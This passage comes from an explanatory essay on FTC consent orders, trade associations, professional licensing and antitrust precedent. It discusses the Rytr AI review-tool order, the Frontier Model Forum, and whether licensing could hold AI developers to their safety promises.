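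X's opponents pointed to its record. Twitter, as X was then called, had been under an FTC order since 2011. In 2019 it admitted targeting advertising at people using phone numbers and email addresses they had supplied to secure their accounts. That led to the 2022 order, which all the commissioners supported, according to the *Letter to FTC on X Petition* from Senator Markey's office. Elon Musk bought the company five months later, so the order was public when he agreed to complete the purchase. The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warned that releasing X from the order would look like "another politically motivated pardon" for people and companies connected to the Trump administration.

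### The Rytr reversal

The commissioners can also reopen an order on their own initiative, as they did in December 2025 for Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the "likely only use" of the assistant's tool for writing testimonials and reviews was to produce fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and its order, which became final on 16 December 2024, prohibited it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Ferguson and another Republican commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, voted against the order.

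A year later Ferguson was chairman, and he and Meador set the order aside by 2–0. They gave their reasons in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The first was that the 2024 complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive, and the commissioners listed three situations in which such a case can succeed:

- The company supplies deceptive marketing material to sellers.
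- Its product is deceptive by nature.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners found none of these in the complaint. The FTC had not alleged that anyone published a false review written with Rytr, and it had acknowledged that the tool could draft honest ones. The commissioners also rejected a second charge, that the service was unfair to consumers, because the FTC had not shown a likely substantial injury in its complaint or weighed it against the tool's benefits. They concluded that because the order corrected no violation, it protected nobody and burdened AI innovation.

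The legal argument is partly persuasive, because the 2024 complaint never linked Rytr's records to a published fake review. But it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need tens of thousands of reviews. Ferguson's comparison of Rytr with makers of pencils and typewriters is also weak, because Rytr, unlike those tools, had a setting for testimonials.

The commissioners also cited President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI, which is a weak basis for reopening this case. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the executive order told agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's AI order. The FTC had instead brought the Rytr case under Section 5. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 largely answers this objection, because it expressly called on the FTC to review all its final orders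 and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

A more serious problem is that the commissioners relied on no new facts about Rytr and no change in Section 5. The main change since 2024 was in the Commission's membership. Rytr was happy to be released, so nobody in the proceeding had a reason to defend the order. The FTC did not have to give Rytr the usual 30 days to respond, because the company had waived them.

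Hogan Lovells called the reversal rare, and an order about a broken promise would have a stronger legal basis. The FTC accused Rytr of helping other people to deceive, not of breaking a promise, and that is harder to establish than a company's own false statement. The commissioners said they would keep pursuing companies that mislead consumers about what their AI can do. DiResta gives the example of Workado, which accepted an order over claims about the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text.

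### Is it good to regulate by settlement?

Consent orders appeal to regulators partly because the alternatives are slow. Before the FTC can make a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice, it must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", and it must offer hearings that allow interested parties limited cross-examination of witnesses. With a consent order, it can settle with one company while it is still learning about a problem, and write different terms for the next company if the first ones work badly.

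The Gateway order shows how little a single settlement may cover. The FTC had made a rule that would have banned nearly all noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a competitor. In 2025 it stopped defending the rule in court and turned to individual cases. Gateway agreed to stop enforcing its noncompetes against nearly 1,800 employees, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Finalizes Consent Order Requiring Employer to End Blanket Noncompete Agreements*. Other employers could keep enforcing theirs unless the FTC pursued them too.

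Other companies also read the orders. Solove and Hartzog's *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) argues that lawyers study the FTC's privacy settlements much as they study court decisions, and advise their clients accordingly. TechFreedom, a think tank that favours lighter regulation of technology, objects to this influence. Its *FTC Should Update Procedural Rules, Avoid First Amendment Concerns* describes the orders as "quasi-regulations" that the FTC imposes on whole industries without making a rule. On this view, the FTC's investigative powers put so much pressure on companies to settle that they seldom challenge its legal theories.

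LabMD's case supports that criticism. The appeals court threw out the order because it required the company to make its data security "reasonable" without defining the term. The FTC had used similar language in consent orders for years, and the companies that signed them had given up the right to object. After the ruling, the FTC began writing more specific security orders. An earlier challenge might have led to clearer orders, which would have helped both the FTC and the companies.

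The lack of court rulings also makes settlements less stable. A judgment that a practice is illegal would constrain later commissioners, but they can abandon an untested theory once a majority no longer believes in it. Lawyers at Wiley observed in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* that greater presidential control is making FTC enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. TechFreedom wants the FTC to make rules about how long orders last and when it may cancel them, partly to protect it from accusations of favouritism. Making rules would be slower than deciding each petition separately, but companies and their critics would know the test in advance.

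How much these objections matter depends on what an order requires. If Northfield promised an annual laboratory test and the FTC holds it to that test, Northfield has little reason to complain that it had no warning. The case for a rule or a court judgment is stronger when the FTC uses a vague promise as the basis for detailed duties the company never offered to accept.

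## How do trade associations differ from professional bodies?

Trade associations have businesses as members, while professional bodies have individuals. Both write codes and can expel members who ignore them. Expulsion rarely stops a company from trading, but it can end a person's career if the law requires membership or a licence to do the work.

Suppose Northfield's chief engineer signs a certificate for a heater test that never took place. The heater makers' association has no power over her, because the company is a member and she is not. If she belongs to an engineering society, it could expel her. If she holds a state licence, the licensing board could take it away, and she might have to change jobs.

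A professional society is a private organisation that people choose to join, and its power comes from their agreement. A licensing board is a state agency with statutory power over everyone who practises the occupation, including those who dislike its rules. People often confuse the two because practitioners tend to run both.

| | Trade association | Voluntary professional society | Licensing board |
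|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Member businesses | Practitioners who join | Everyone who needs the licence |
| Purpose | Members' common commercial interests | Standards, education and the profession's standing | Protection of the public |
| Source of authority | Members' agreement | Members' agreement | Statute |
| Usual entry requirements | A business in the industry, and a fee | Qualifications or experience, and a fee | A degree, practical experience and an exam |
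| Code | Products and business conduct | Ethics and competence | Rules with legal force |
| Discipline | Warning, expulsion | Censure, suspension, expulsion | Suspension or loss of the licence |
| Effect of expulsion | The company keeps trading | The person usually keeps working | The person must stop practising |

Some organisations have features of both trade associations and professional bodies. The California Dental Association enrols dentists and has a code of ethics, but it also lobbies for its members and gets them insurance and loans on favourable terms. It falls in the same federal tax category as chambers of commerce, according to FindLaw's text of a 1999 Supreme Court decision about the association.

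### What a member loses by expulsion

In the 1970s the United States had more than 750,000 graduate engineers, of whom about 325,000 held a state licence, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society had 69,000 members. Even if all of them were licensed, nearly four in five licensed engineers did not belong to it, so the threat of expulsion can't have worried many people.

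More than half of the graduates had no licence either. Many states do not require a licence for engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products, a rule known as the industrial exemption. Northfield's chief engineer may therefore not need a licence, in which case the board has no licence to revoke.

Membership can be valuable even when people can work without it. About three-quarters of California's practising dentists belonged to the California Dental Association in the 1990s. The association estimated that a selection of its services was potentially worth between $22,739 and $65,127 to members. A dentist who refused to withdraw an advertisement that broke the association's code could lose those benefits, along with a membership that dentists believed the public recognised.

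A professional body can also damage a member's reputation. At one meeting, the conduct committee of ICMA, an association of city and county managers, recommended that the board publicly censure and expel one member, and privately censured two others. A town council hiring a manager can find out about a public censure, but a private one probably does the manager little harm.

Disciplining members also carries risks for the organisation. Tenenbaum, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Ethics Codes Done Right*, advise associations that a member facing an adverse decision is entitled to notice, a chance to respond and an appeal, and that an expelled member may sue for defamation. The lawyer Rob Portman, in Associations Now's *Associations Settle Antitrust Charges Stemming From Ethics Codes*, recommended codes that members "should but are not required to follow", because enforcement takes time and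 money. This advice is sensible for an association that wants to avoid lawsuits, but it leaves the public with an unenforced code.

### Competition law and the professions

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. A code can be such an agreement whether the association's members are companies or people, since dentists compete with one another just as heater makers do. Tenenbaum and colleagues describe consent orders that the FTC obtained in 2014 and 2015 over the codes of a music teachers' association and a group of 26 livestock-breeding companies. Professional bodies once hoped for more lenient treatment on the ground that they serve the public as well as themselves, but four Supreme Court decisions have mostly denied them this.

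The first began in 1971, when a married couple named Goldfarb were buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia. They needed a lawyer to check the seller's title. The county bar association's published list of minimum fees set the price at 1 per cent of the property's value. The Goldfarbs wrote to 36 other lawyers. Nineteen replied, and none offered to charge less.

In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the county bar association was voluntary and had no formal power to enforce its list of minimum fees. The Virginia State Bar could threaten discipline because every lawyer in the state had to belong to it. It had issued an opinion that habitually charging less than the local minimum raised a presumption of misconduct. Although it had never formally disciplined anyone over fees, lawyers knew that their livelihoods were at risk. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that many would have complied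 even without this threat, to avoid discrediting themselves in the profession.

The Court held that both bodies had taken part in price fixing and that the "learned professions" had no general exemption from the Sherman Act. The State Bar's official status did not protect it, because Virginia had never required a price floor. Since then, professional bodies have had to defend their codes under competition law. However, the Court added in a footnote that a practice that would be illegal in an ordinary business might deserve different treatment in a profession.

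Three years later, the National Society of Professional Engineers tested that footnote when the government sued over its code, which barred members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work, making bridges and buildings less safe.

The trial court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real, and the Supreme Court agreed that it didn't need to. In the reasoning reproduced in Lumen Learning's *Cases* (2014), the Court called the Society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court's task was to assess how an agreement affects competition, and Congress had already decided that competition is good for quality and safety as well as price. An individual customer could ignore price, and an individual engineer could refuse to quote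 early, but the profession could not make that choice for everyone.

As a result, an industry body cannot justify suppressing competition simply by showing that competition is dangerous. After the decision, the Society could still write safety standards, and the Court said it could ask for permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. MTSU's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* adds that the Society's constitutional right to free speech did not protect the ban.

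The California Dental Association's code prohibited false or misleading advertising, but the FTC found that the association had also objected to truthful claims about low prices and to phrases like "gentle dentistry in a caring environment". The association argued that the FTC had no power over a nonprofit body. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC Act covered the association because its insurance, loans and lobbying clearly brought its dentists economic benefits. The Court did not specify how much of an organisation's activity must serve its members' profit, though it suggested that a body devoted solely to professional education might be outside the Act.

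The justices split 5–4 on the advertising rules. The appeals court had condemned the rules after a "quick look", an abbreviated analysis that courts use when the harm to competition is obvious. The majority thought the harm was not obvious, because patients have trouble judging dental work. When a filling fails, the patient may not know whether to blame the dentist or "a very tough walnut". A rule against unverifiable claims might therefore help patients choose. The dissenters answered that the association had made almost no attempt to separate true claims from false ones. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court, where the association won in 2000.

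Since that decision, the FTC has had clear authority over many nonprofit bodies, but it may need more evidence to defeat a rule that plausibly protects uninformed customers. That could help an AI industry body that wanted to bar its members from making unsupported safety claims. Few buyers can check such claims, so the body could make much the same argument as the dentists.

The fourth case concerned North Carolina's dental licensing board. Dentists in the state earned substantial fees from whitening teeth until non-dentists began to offer the service for less. The dentists complained to the board, mostly about prices and seldom about harm to patients. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the competitors to stop, many with a warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime.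 It also wrote to shopping malls that rented space to the competitors. The competitors left the market, although state law did not specify that whitening was dentistry.

States can restrict competition without breaking federal antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the board claimed the same immunity, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected its claim 6–3. A board controlled by active practitioners has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not compete in the same market, must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and must review their substance rather than merely have the power to do so. The majority thought such a board resembled a private trade association in important ways, whatever the state called it.

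States can still put dentists on dental boards, and the majority praised the professions' long tradition of writing their own ethical rules. But a state that wants immunity for such a board has to pay an independent supervisor who understands the board's decisions well enough to overrule them.

### Could an existing body discipline AI developers?

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the leading AI developers have to a trade association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its members fund it and their representatives sit on its board, but it does not lobby.

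The Frontier Model Forum is fairly demanding about which companies it admits. Under the criteria in its *Membership*, a company must publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks of its models, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release and that it supports outside evaluations. These are conditions for joining, and the published criteria include no procedure for expelling a member that later drops its reviews. The Forum's bylaws may contain one, but the members' own representatives would presumably have to use it against a company that helps fund the Forum.

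An expelled developer could still train and release models. It might lose access to the information that Forum members share and have used against distillation, the training of a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. The other members would also lose the expelled company's information, so they would have a reason not to expel it.

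This exchange may also make it easier for the FTC to regulate the Forum. A body that did only safety research could argue that it resembles the purely educational organisation the Supreme Court mentioned in the California Dental case, but that argument is harder to make for a body that helps its members protect their profits.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been planning a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modelled on FINRA, the private self-regulatory organisation that makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Most firms that sell securities to the American public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion can close a brokerage. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI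 companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. A developer could leave the new body and keep operating unless a law made membership compulsory.

Computing societies can discipline individuals instead. The best known are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), both based in the United States, and BCS, the British chartered institute for information technology. All three expect members to follow a code of conduct and can expel them.

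ACM's ethics committee handles complaints under its code. In the 2022 version of ACM's enforcement rules, penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include bans on attending ACM conferences and on publishing in some or all of its journals. A member has 30 days to appeal, but must offer new material or other information that could change the result. These penalties could hurt an academic researcher, who needs to publish, but an engineer at an AI company who never submits a paper could ignore most of them.

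Secrecy further limits the effect, because an employer cannot take a finding into account if nobody outside the process learns of it. Some people want ACM to be more forthcoming about the violations it finds, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Other societies, such as the Australian Computer Society (ACS), have similar systems. Anyone can complain about an ACS member, and a disciplinary committee deals with substantiated complaints, according to the society's *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints*.

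None of these societies controls who may work on AI. BCS can award and withdraw chartered status, which some employers value, but AI companies can hire people without it. The societies also cannot punish a company for breaking a promise. If a company released a model without the tests it had promised, a complainant would have to name a member who worked there and show what that person did wrong.

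### Would licensing AI engineers bind their employers?

A licence binds the person who holds it, but it constrains an employer only if the law also requires a licensed person's approval before the employer can act. For example, a property developer building an office block usually needs plans sealed by a licensed engineer. If the engineer refuses to seal unsafe plans, the developer has to change them or find another engineer willing to risk losing their licence.

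A legislature could create something similar for AI. It might bar a company from releasing a frontier model until a licensed evaluator certifies that the company ran every test in its safety framework. Without that requirement, the company could overrule its licensed staff or give the work to someone else.

The main argument for making AI engineering a profession is that it would give engineers a duty separate from the one they owe their employer. An engineer told to sign a false test report could answer that she would lose her licence, and her manager would know that any other licensed engineer faced the same risk. Professional norms may also work without punishment. The Virginia lawyers kept to their fee schedule although the State Bar had never disciplined anyone for ignoring it. Their case is an awkward precedent, however, because following the norm made them richer, while a norm that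 delays a product launch would make AI engineers poorer.

An engineer who refuses an order because of a professional duty can still lose her job. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's highest court considered the case of a doctor who had objected to developing a drug for infants because it contained saccharin. The court accepted that a code of ethics can sometimes protect an employee from dismissal for refusing to break it. But the doctor lost because the court saw the dispute as a difference of medical opinion and found no clear rule that the work would have violated.

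An AI engineer would often have the same difficulty, because the field has little settled practice. A dental board can compare a filling with what competent dentists normally do, but AI developers do not yet agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities or on what result should stop a release. Stelling and colleagues found wide gaps between companies' safety frameworks, which is one sign of this disagreement.

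ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. American licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam anyway in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers required the licence, so few engineers had a reason to get one. A voluntary licence for AI engineers might fail for the same reason.

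The people who break a company's safety commitments may not be engineers. Executives and boards decide when to release a model, how much to spend on security and whether to weaken a safety framework. An engineer can refuse to falsify a test but can't make the chief executive wait for the result. One option is to hold executives personally accountable, as Britain does in finance, where regulators must approve banks' most senior managers. That would cover the people who make these decisions, but it has little to do with professional training in AI.

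A licensing board would also need members who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies that build them. Such a board might define AI engineering so broadly that small developers needed a licence to compete with its members' employers, much as North Carolina's dentists treated teeth whitening as dentistry. The state would need a supervisor with no stake in the industry and enough technical knowledge to overrule the board. The risk would be smaller if the licence covered only the evaluators who certify safety tests, because the board would have no say over who may build a model.

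## What does an order require of an industry body, and does it bind the members?

An FTC order against an industry body binds the body and the people who act for it. It does not bind members merely because they are members, though it can require the body to put pressure on them.

The FTC's best-documented orders against industry associations stopped them from restricting competition, which they had usually done through a code of ethics. None of these orders made a member honour a code, but a regulator that wanted members to keep a promise could still borrow many of the clauses.

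### The music teachers' order

The Music Teachers National Association (MTNA) is a professional body with more than 20,000 members and about 500 affiliated state and local associations. In 2004 it added a rule to its code that teachers "shall not actively recruit students from another studio". The FTC (2013) alleged that the rule restrained competition and announced a settlement in December 2013. The order became final the following April (FTC, 2014). MTNA did not admit breaking the law.

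The FTC's order, *In the Matter of Music Teachers National Association, Inc*, prohibits MTNA from "regulating" the solicitation of teaching work. The order defines that word to include recommending a rule to members, threatening to discipline them and making informal inquiries, so MTNA could not replace its ban with advice. It could still make reasonable rules against false or deceptive claims by its members, and rules for the judges at its music competitions. Some people had worried that judges would use competitions to recruit students.

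MTNA also had to cut ties with any affiliate that it knew was restricting solicitation, price advertising or price competition. Some affiliates had gone further than MTNA's own code by telling members not to charge less than the local average or not to offer free lessons.

The order gave MTNA 60 days to delete the rule from its documents and website. It also set out in detail whom MTNA had to tell, and when:

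| Who had to hear about the settlement | How and when |
|---|---|
| Leaders, employees and affiliates | A copy of the FTC's statement within 30 days |
| Existing members | A copy with the 2014–15 dues statement, and with each renewal notice for five years |
| New members | A copy within 30 days of joining, for five years |
| Readers of MTNA's magazine | The statement in the next issue, and again around the first two anniversaries |
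| The public | A notice on the code of ethics page for five years |

The magazine had to print the statement in its normal font for feature articles, presumably so that MTNA could not hide it in small print. The FTC wrote the statement as a letter on MTNA's letterhead, beginning "Dear Member". It quoted the offending rule, explained the allegation and listed examples of rules that affiliates would have to drop, such as one against criticising colleagues or their students.

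An officer of each affiliate then had to sign MTNA's *FTC Certification Form*, certifying that on the day of signing the affiliate had no rule that restricted members from soliciting work, advertising their prices or competing on price. The form shows that the 120-day period ran from 30 April to 28 August 2014. Affiliates that needed longer could ask for an extension, to 250 days in all.

MTNA had to disaffiliate any affiliate that neither signed in time nor obtained an extension, and the affiliate could not describe itself as affiliated with MTNA until it signed. If an affiliate later adopted a banned rule, MTNA had to exclude it for a year, unless an officer confirmed in a verified statement that the affiliate had dropped the rule and would not bring it back. MTNA had to act only when it had information that would convince a reasonable person that an affiliate was breaking the terms, and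 it did not have to inspect its affiliates.

MTNA also had to appoint an antitrust compliance officer, who for the first three years had to be its chief executive. Every year for five years, it had to train its employees and leaders in person, including the presidents of the state associations. It had to keep records of any complaints and give people a confidential way to report violations. It also had to send the FTC seven scheduled reports over five years, and FTC staff could inspect its records on five days' notice.

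Most of the notice and training duties ended after five years. The ban, the affiliation rule and the compliance officer last for the order's full 20-year term, until 2034. The order did not require MTNA to pay anything. The National Law Review's *Reminder to Trade Association Members* described two similar FTC settlements, with associations of property managers and singing teachers, and noted that the burden of such orders is years of compliance work and the risk of large fines for a later breach.

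### Four other industry bodies

The FTC used similar terms for other bodies, with changes to suit each one.

| Body | Members | Type | What the FTC objected to | A notable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Association of Legal Support Professionals (CALSPro) | Companies and individuals | Mixed | Rules against undercutting or criticising other members, or approaching their staff without warning | Disciplining members who fail to comply with the order |
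| Professional Skaters Association (PSA) | About 6,400 coaches | Professional | Rules against soliciting another coach's pupils and giving free lessons | Telling two other skating organisations that it would no longer enforce such rules for them |
| National Association of Animal Breeders (NAAB) | About 24 regular members, many of which sell bull semen | Trade | Rules against naming competitors in comparisons and disclosing the price of bulls | Members' delegates certify that they have read the FTC's statement before attending events |
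| National Association of Music Merchants (NAMM) | More than 9,000 members in the musical products business | Trade | Meetings at which members shared information about prices | A lawyer at events for three years |

The orders' terms differed little between professional and trade associations, since the members of both compete with one another. The FTC also used the labels inconsistently, calling the skating coaches' body a trade association in its *Analysis to Aid Public Comment* but referring to the animal breeders' activities "as a professional association" in their order.

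The Professional Skaters Association (PSA), which represents skating coaches, had much more power over its members than MTNA did. US Figure Skating required coaches to belong to the PSA if their skaters entered its qualifying competitions, so a suspended coach could lose clients. The PSA had enforced its rule against at least nine coaches since 2006, with penalties ranging from a private admonition to suspension. According to the FTC, the PSA had punished coaches even when pupils and their parents had compelling reasons to switch. The FTC's *In the Matter of Professional Skaters Association, Inc* ended these restrictions but let the PSA keep rules to prevent the abuse of children and to stop coaches from approaching a skater in the middle of a lesson.

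The FTC alleged that NAMM had organised meetings where its members were encouraged to discuss prices and business strategy. The case did not involve a code. NAMM (2009) responded that the FTC had not alleged a collusive agreement or any injury to consumers.

The resulting order, the FTC's *In the Matter of National Association of Music Merchants, Inc* (2009), required an antitrust lawyer to attend NAMM's events and board meetings for three years. NAMM had to record its panel discussions and keep the recordings for five years. Its compliance officer had to approve any speech or document about pricing by NAMM's directors or staff before they used it. NAMM also had to file ten annual reports, twice as many as MTNA. Following these procedures would not excuse NAMM if it broke the main ban on encouraging members to exchange price information. However, the order allowed NAMM to publish information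 on product safety.

An order covers only the conduct it describes. The animal breeders' 2015 order dealt with advertising and the disclosure of prices. In August 2017 the FTC announced a second case against the same association, this time over rules that the FTC said restrained competition to buy dairy bulls. That case ended in another consent order.

### Did the FTC pick on small associations?

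Critics thought the FTC had chosen associations that could not afford to fight. Ehart (2015), in *Antitrust dangers lurk beneath ice in ethics codes*, reported that six small associations had settled within about a year and called them "low-hanging fruit". The skating coaches' association, which had revenue of $1.6 million, received a subpoena just after Thanksgiving in 2013 for all its records, due before Christmas.

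MTNA had a similar complaint. Its staff of 12 had to compile 17 years of records, according to Fox News' *FTC takes on music teachers*. In a statement quoted in a hostile Washington Times editorial (2013), MTNA said that its code was voluntary and that it had never enforced the rule on recruiting. It said the FTC had given it a choice between settling and spending "hundreds of thousands of membership dues dollars" on a legal fight.

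The FTC received about 230 public comments on the music teachers' settlement and answered the main objections in a letter, *In the Matter of Music Teachers National Association, Inc* (2014). The FTC pointed out that MTNA had adopted an enforcement process in the same year as its rule against recruiting. An ethics committee could refer serious cases to the board, which could expel the member. MTNA had posted this procedure on its website and removed it during the investigation. Even if MTNA never punished anyone for recruiting, as it claimed, a teacher who read the procedure would have had reason to worry.

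The FTC said it wanted an order even though MTNA had already deleted the rule, because without one MTNA could have brought the rule back once the investigation ended. The harm was the loss of recruiting, which lets families learn about cheaper or better teachers. The FTC did not accept that other forms of advertising made up for this loss.

Over a longer period, the FTC has also pursued powerful associations, so the charge that it pursues only the weak is hard to sustain. In 1979 it issued an order against the American Medical Association over similar restrictions on doctors. The association took the case to the Supreme Court, which divided equally in 1982 and so left the order in place, as modified by an appeals court. In 1993 the FTC issued an order over advertising against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had already lost its Supreme Court case over competitive bidding.

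But the critics were right that defending itself is expensive for a small association. The FTC's letter also gave no estimate of what the recruiting rule had cost families, and the economist Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution asked Fox News how the rule harmed consumers at all. The case against the skating coaches was stronger, because their association had actually punished people and many coaches could not afford to leave it. To avoid this kind of trouble, an association can ask FTC staff for an advisory opinion on a proposed rule, as the FTC suggested in 2014.

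### Whom an order binds

The music teachers' order defines MTNA to include its directors, officers, employees, agents, representatives and committees. It defines "member" separately and gives members no duties. When some commenters objected that the FTC was regulating music teachers, the agency replied that the order "applies to MTNA only". A teacher who thinks it rude to recruit a colleague's students can still refuse to do it.

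The order can cover a person in one role but not in another. A piano teacher on MTNA's ethics committee cannot use that position to investigate a colleague for recruiting, but she can run her own studio as she likes.

An association also can't get around an order by acting through someone else. The ban on MTNA covers what it does "directly or indirectly, or through any corporate or other device". NAMM's settlement agreement with the FTC went further and bound the parties needed to deliver the order's full relief as if they had signed it.

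Federal court orders can also cover outsiders who help a defendant. For example, the 2014 order in Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wordsmart Corporation et al*, a telemarketing case, defined the defendants' representatives to include anyone "in active concert or participation" with them who had received actual notice of the order. If a court issued an order in those terms against the heater makers' association, a member that knew about the order and helped the association evade it could be in contempt, but not a member that only continued to make heaters.

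Members still have to obey the underlying law. The FTC told the music teachers that each could decide independently not to recruit, but that they could not agree with one another not to. In its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2013), the FTC had accused both the associations "and their respective members" of making such agreements, yet it sought orders only against the associations. One association is much easier to supervise than 20,000 teachers. If a few teachers made their own pact, the FTC would have to bring a new case against them. It could treat the pact as a breach of MTNA's order only if MTNA was involved.

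The orders for the legal support professionals, skating coaches and animal breeders are less clear about whether they bind members. They require each association to discipline its members for "failure to comply fully with this Order", although the order's duties fall on the association. The clause probably matters most when members do the association's work, for example when volunteers try to enforce a banned rule. The matching clause in MTNA's order covers only leaders, employees and agents.

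### Notices of Penalty Offenses

Those not bound by a litigated FTC order can still owe civil penalties under Section 5(m)(1)(B) of the FTC Act if they knowingly engage in conduct that the FTC condemned in that order. The section expressly excludes consent orders.

Knowledge is hard to prove, so the FTC sends companies a Notice of Penalty Offenses, which it describes as a list of types of conduct it has already condemned in litigated orders. A company that has received the notice will struggle to argue that it did not know.

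The FTC revived this tool on a large scale in October 2021, when it sent one notice to 70 for-profit colleges and another, about deceptive endorsements and testimonials, to more than 700 companies. Recipients of the second notice included advertisers, retailers and well-known consumer brands, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Revives Penalty Offense Authority to Issue Notices Concerning Endorsements* (2021).

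Kelley Drye's *Flexing the Agency's Muscles* predicted that the notices would make companies review their marketing and give the FTC more leverage in investigations. The firm was less sure that the FTC would win penalties in court. The copy on Mondaq cites *United States v. Hopkins Dodge*, in which an appeals court ruled against the government because the FTC had not made the specific findings the statute requires. A company could therefore argue that the old case underlying a notice did not address the conduct the company is now accused of.

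A notice could not have extended the music teachers' order to other associations, because that order was a settlement. Competition cases face a further obstacle, because Section 5(m)(1)(B) covers "unfair or deceptive" practices, and "unfair methods of competition" are a separate category under Section 5. The FTC charged the animal breeders with unfair methods of competition in its complaint, *In the Matter of National Association of Animal Breeders, Inc*.

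A false promise fits the provision better, because it can be deceptive. Suppose Northfield fights the FTC over its claim to have tested its heaters, and the FTC wins. The FTC could send the other thirty-nine members of the association a notice based on that decision. Any member that then knowingly made the same kind of false claim could owe penalties, even though it had no part in Northfield's case. If Northfield settles, the other members don't face that risk.

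This gives the FTC a reason to litigate some cases it could settle. But the deterrent applies only to the false claim, so a heater maker could avoid penalties by saying nothing about testing.

### How an order reaches members indirectly

The FTC can influence members without making them parties to the order, by controlling what the association tells them and what it requires for membership.

In the music teachers' case, the notices mainly told members about a freedom they had gained. A teacher who had avoided recruiting for fear of a complaint now knew that MTNA could not punish her. Notice works well for this purpose because the teacher can benefit without anyone else's cooperation. It would do less to make members accept a new burden. For example, forty letters about annual testing might not persuade any heater maker to pay a laboratory.

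Certification requires more, though its value depends on what people have to certify. The FTC required the animal breeders' delegates to certify only that they had received and read its statement. An officer of each MTNA affiliate had to sign a claim about the affiliate's own rules, which someone could later check against those rules. But the certification described the rules only as they stood on a single day, and it went to MTNA instead of the FTC.

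The FTC had no order against any local music teachers' association, but MTNA would violate the FTC's order against it if it kept an affiliate that refused to sign. Each violation could have cost MTNA up to $16,000 at the time. A local association therefore had to give up its rules or lose its affiliation with MTNA. If it left, it could keep its rules unless the FTC brought a separate case against it.

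A regulator could use the same clauses to support a safety promise. If the claim about annual testing is false, the FTC could accuse the heater makers' association itself of deception. A consent order might then prohibit the association from making the claim unless it held a current laboratory certificate from every member, and require it to remove any member that did not supply one. The order would not bind Northfield, but Northfield would have to test its heaters to remain a member.

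The four existing orders that dealt with codes all allow the association to enforce reasonable rules against members' false or deceptive claims, so an association under such an order could discipline a heater maker that lied about its tests. Expelling a competitor for not testing at all would need more care under competition law.

The threat of removal would work best on members who need to belong, as many skating coaches did. Northfield could simply leave.

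## How are orders monitored, and what does breaking one cost?

The FTC monitors most orders by reading what the company sends it. It also requires some companies to pay an outside assessor for regular reports. Courts can count violations of an order in several ways, so the maximum penalty for the same conduct may be tens of thousands of dollars or a few billion.

### Who checks that a company obeys?

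The cheapest check is the company's own compliance report. If the FTC ordered Northfield to test its heaters, Northfield would normally have to explain in a sworn statement how it was complying. Gray (2018) points out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* that anyone can read a company's first compliance report in full, so a laboratory that never received Northfield's heaters could spot a false claim that it had tested them. Lying in the report is also a crime. But a sworn report can't reveal a mistake that nobody at the company has noticed. If Northfield unknowingly tested its heaters against an outdated standard, it could honestly swear that it had complied.

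To check a company's compliance report, the FTC can require the company to keep records and hand them over on request. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Relief* (2012), filed against Google, includes a copy of the company's 2011 privacy order. The order required Google to keep users' complaints for six months, its public statements about privacy for three years, and, for five years, any document that called its compliance into question. Such documents are very useful to an investigator, but they exist only if someone at the company wrote the problem down. Six months is a short time to keep complaints, because the FTC may not hear of a problem until much later.

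The Google order also required an assessment by an independent professional every two years for 20 years. An FTC official had to approve the assessors, but Google hired and paid them. Only the first report went to the FTC automatically. Google kept the later ones and had ten days to produce them if the FTC asked.

FTC officials called these assessments audits when they announced the orders against Google and Facebook. One predicted that an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gray, a lawyer who had worked on the FTC's case against Google, later read the published versions and found them much more limited. The Google assessments covered seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme, staff to work on it and a process for assessing risks. The assessors started from "management assertions", the company's own statements about its controls,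 and looked for evidence that those controls existed.

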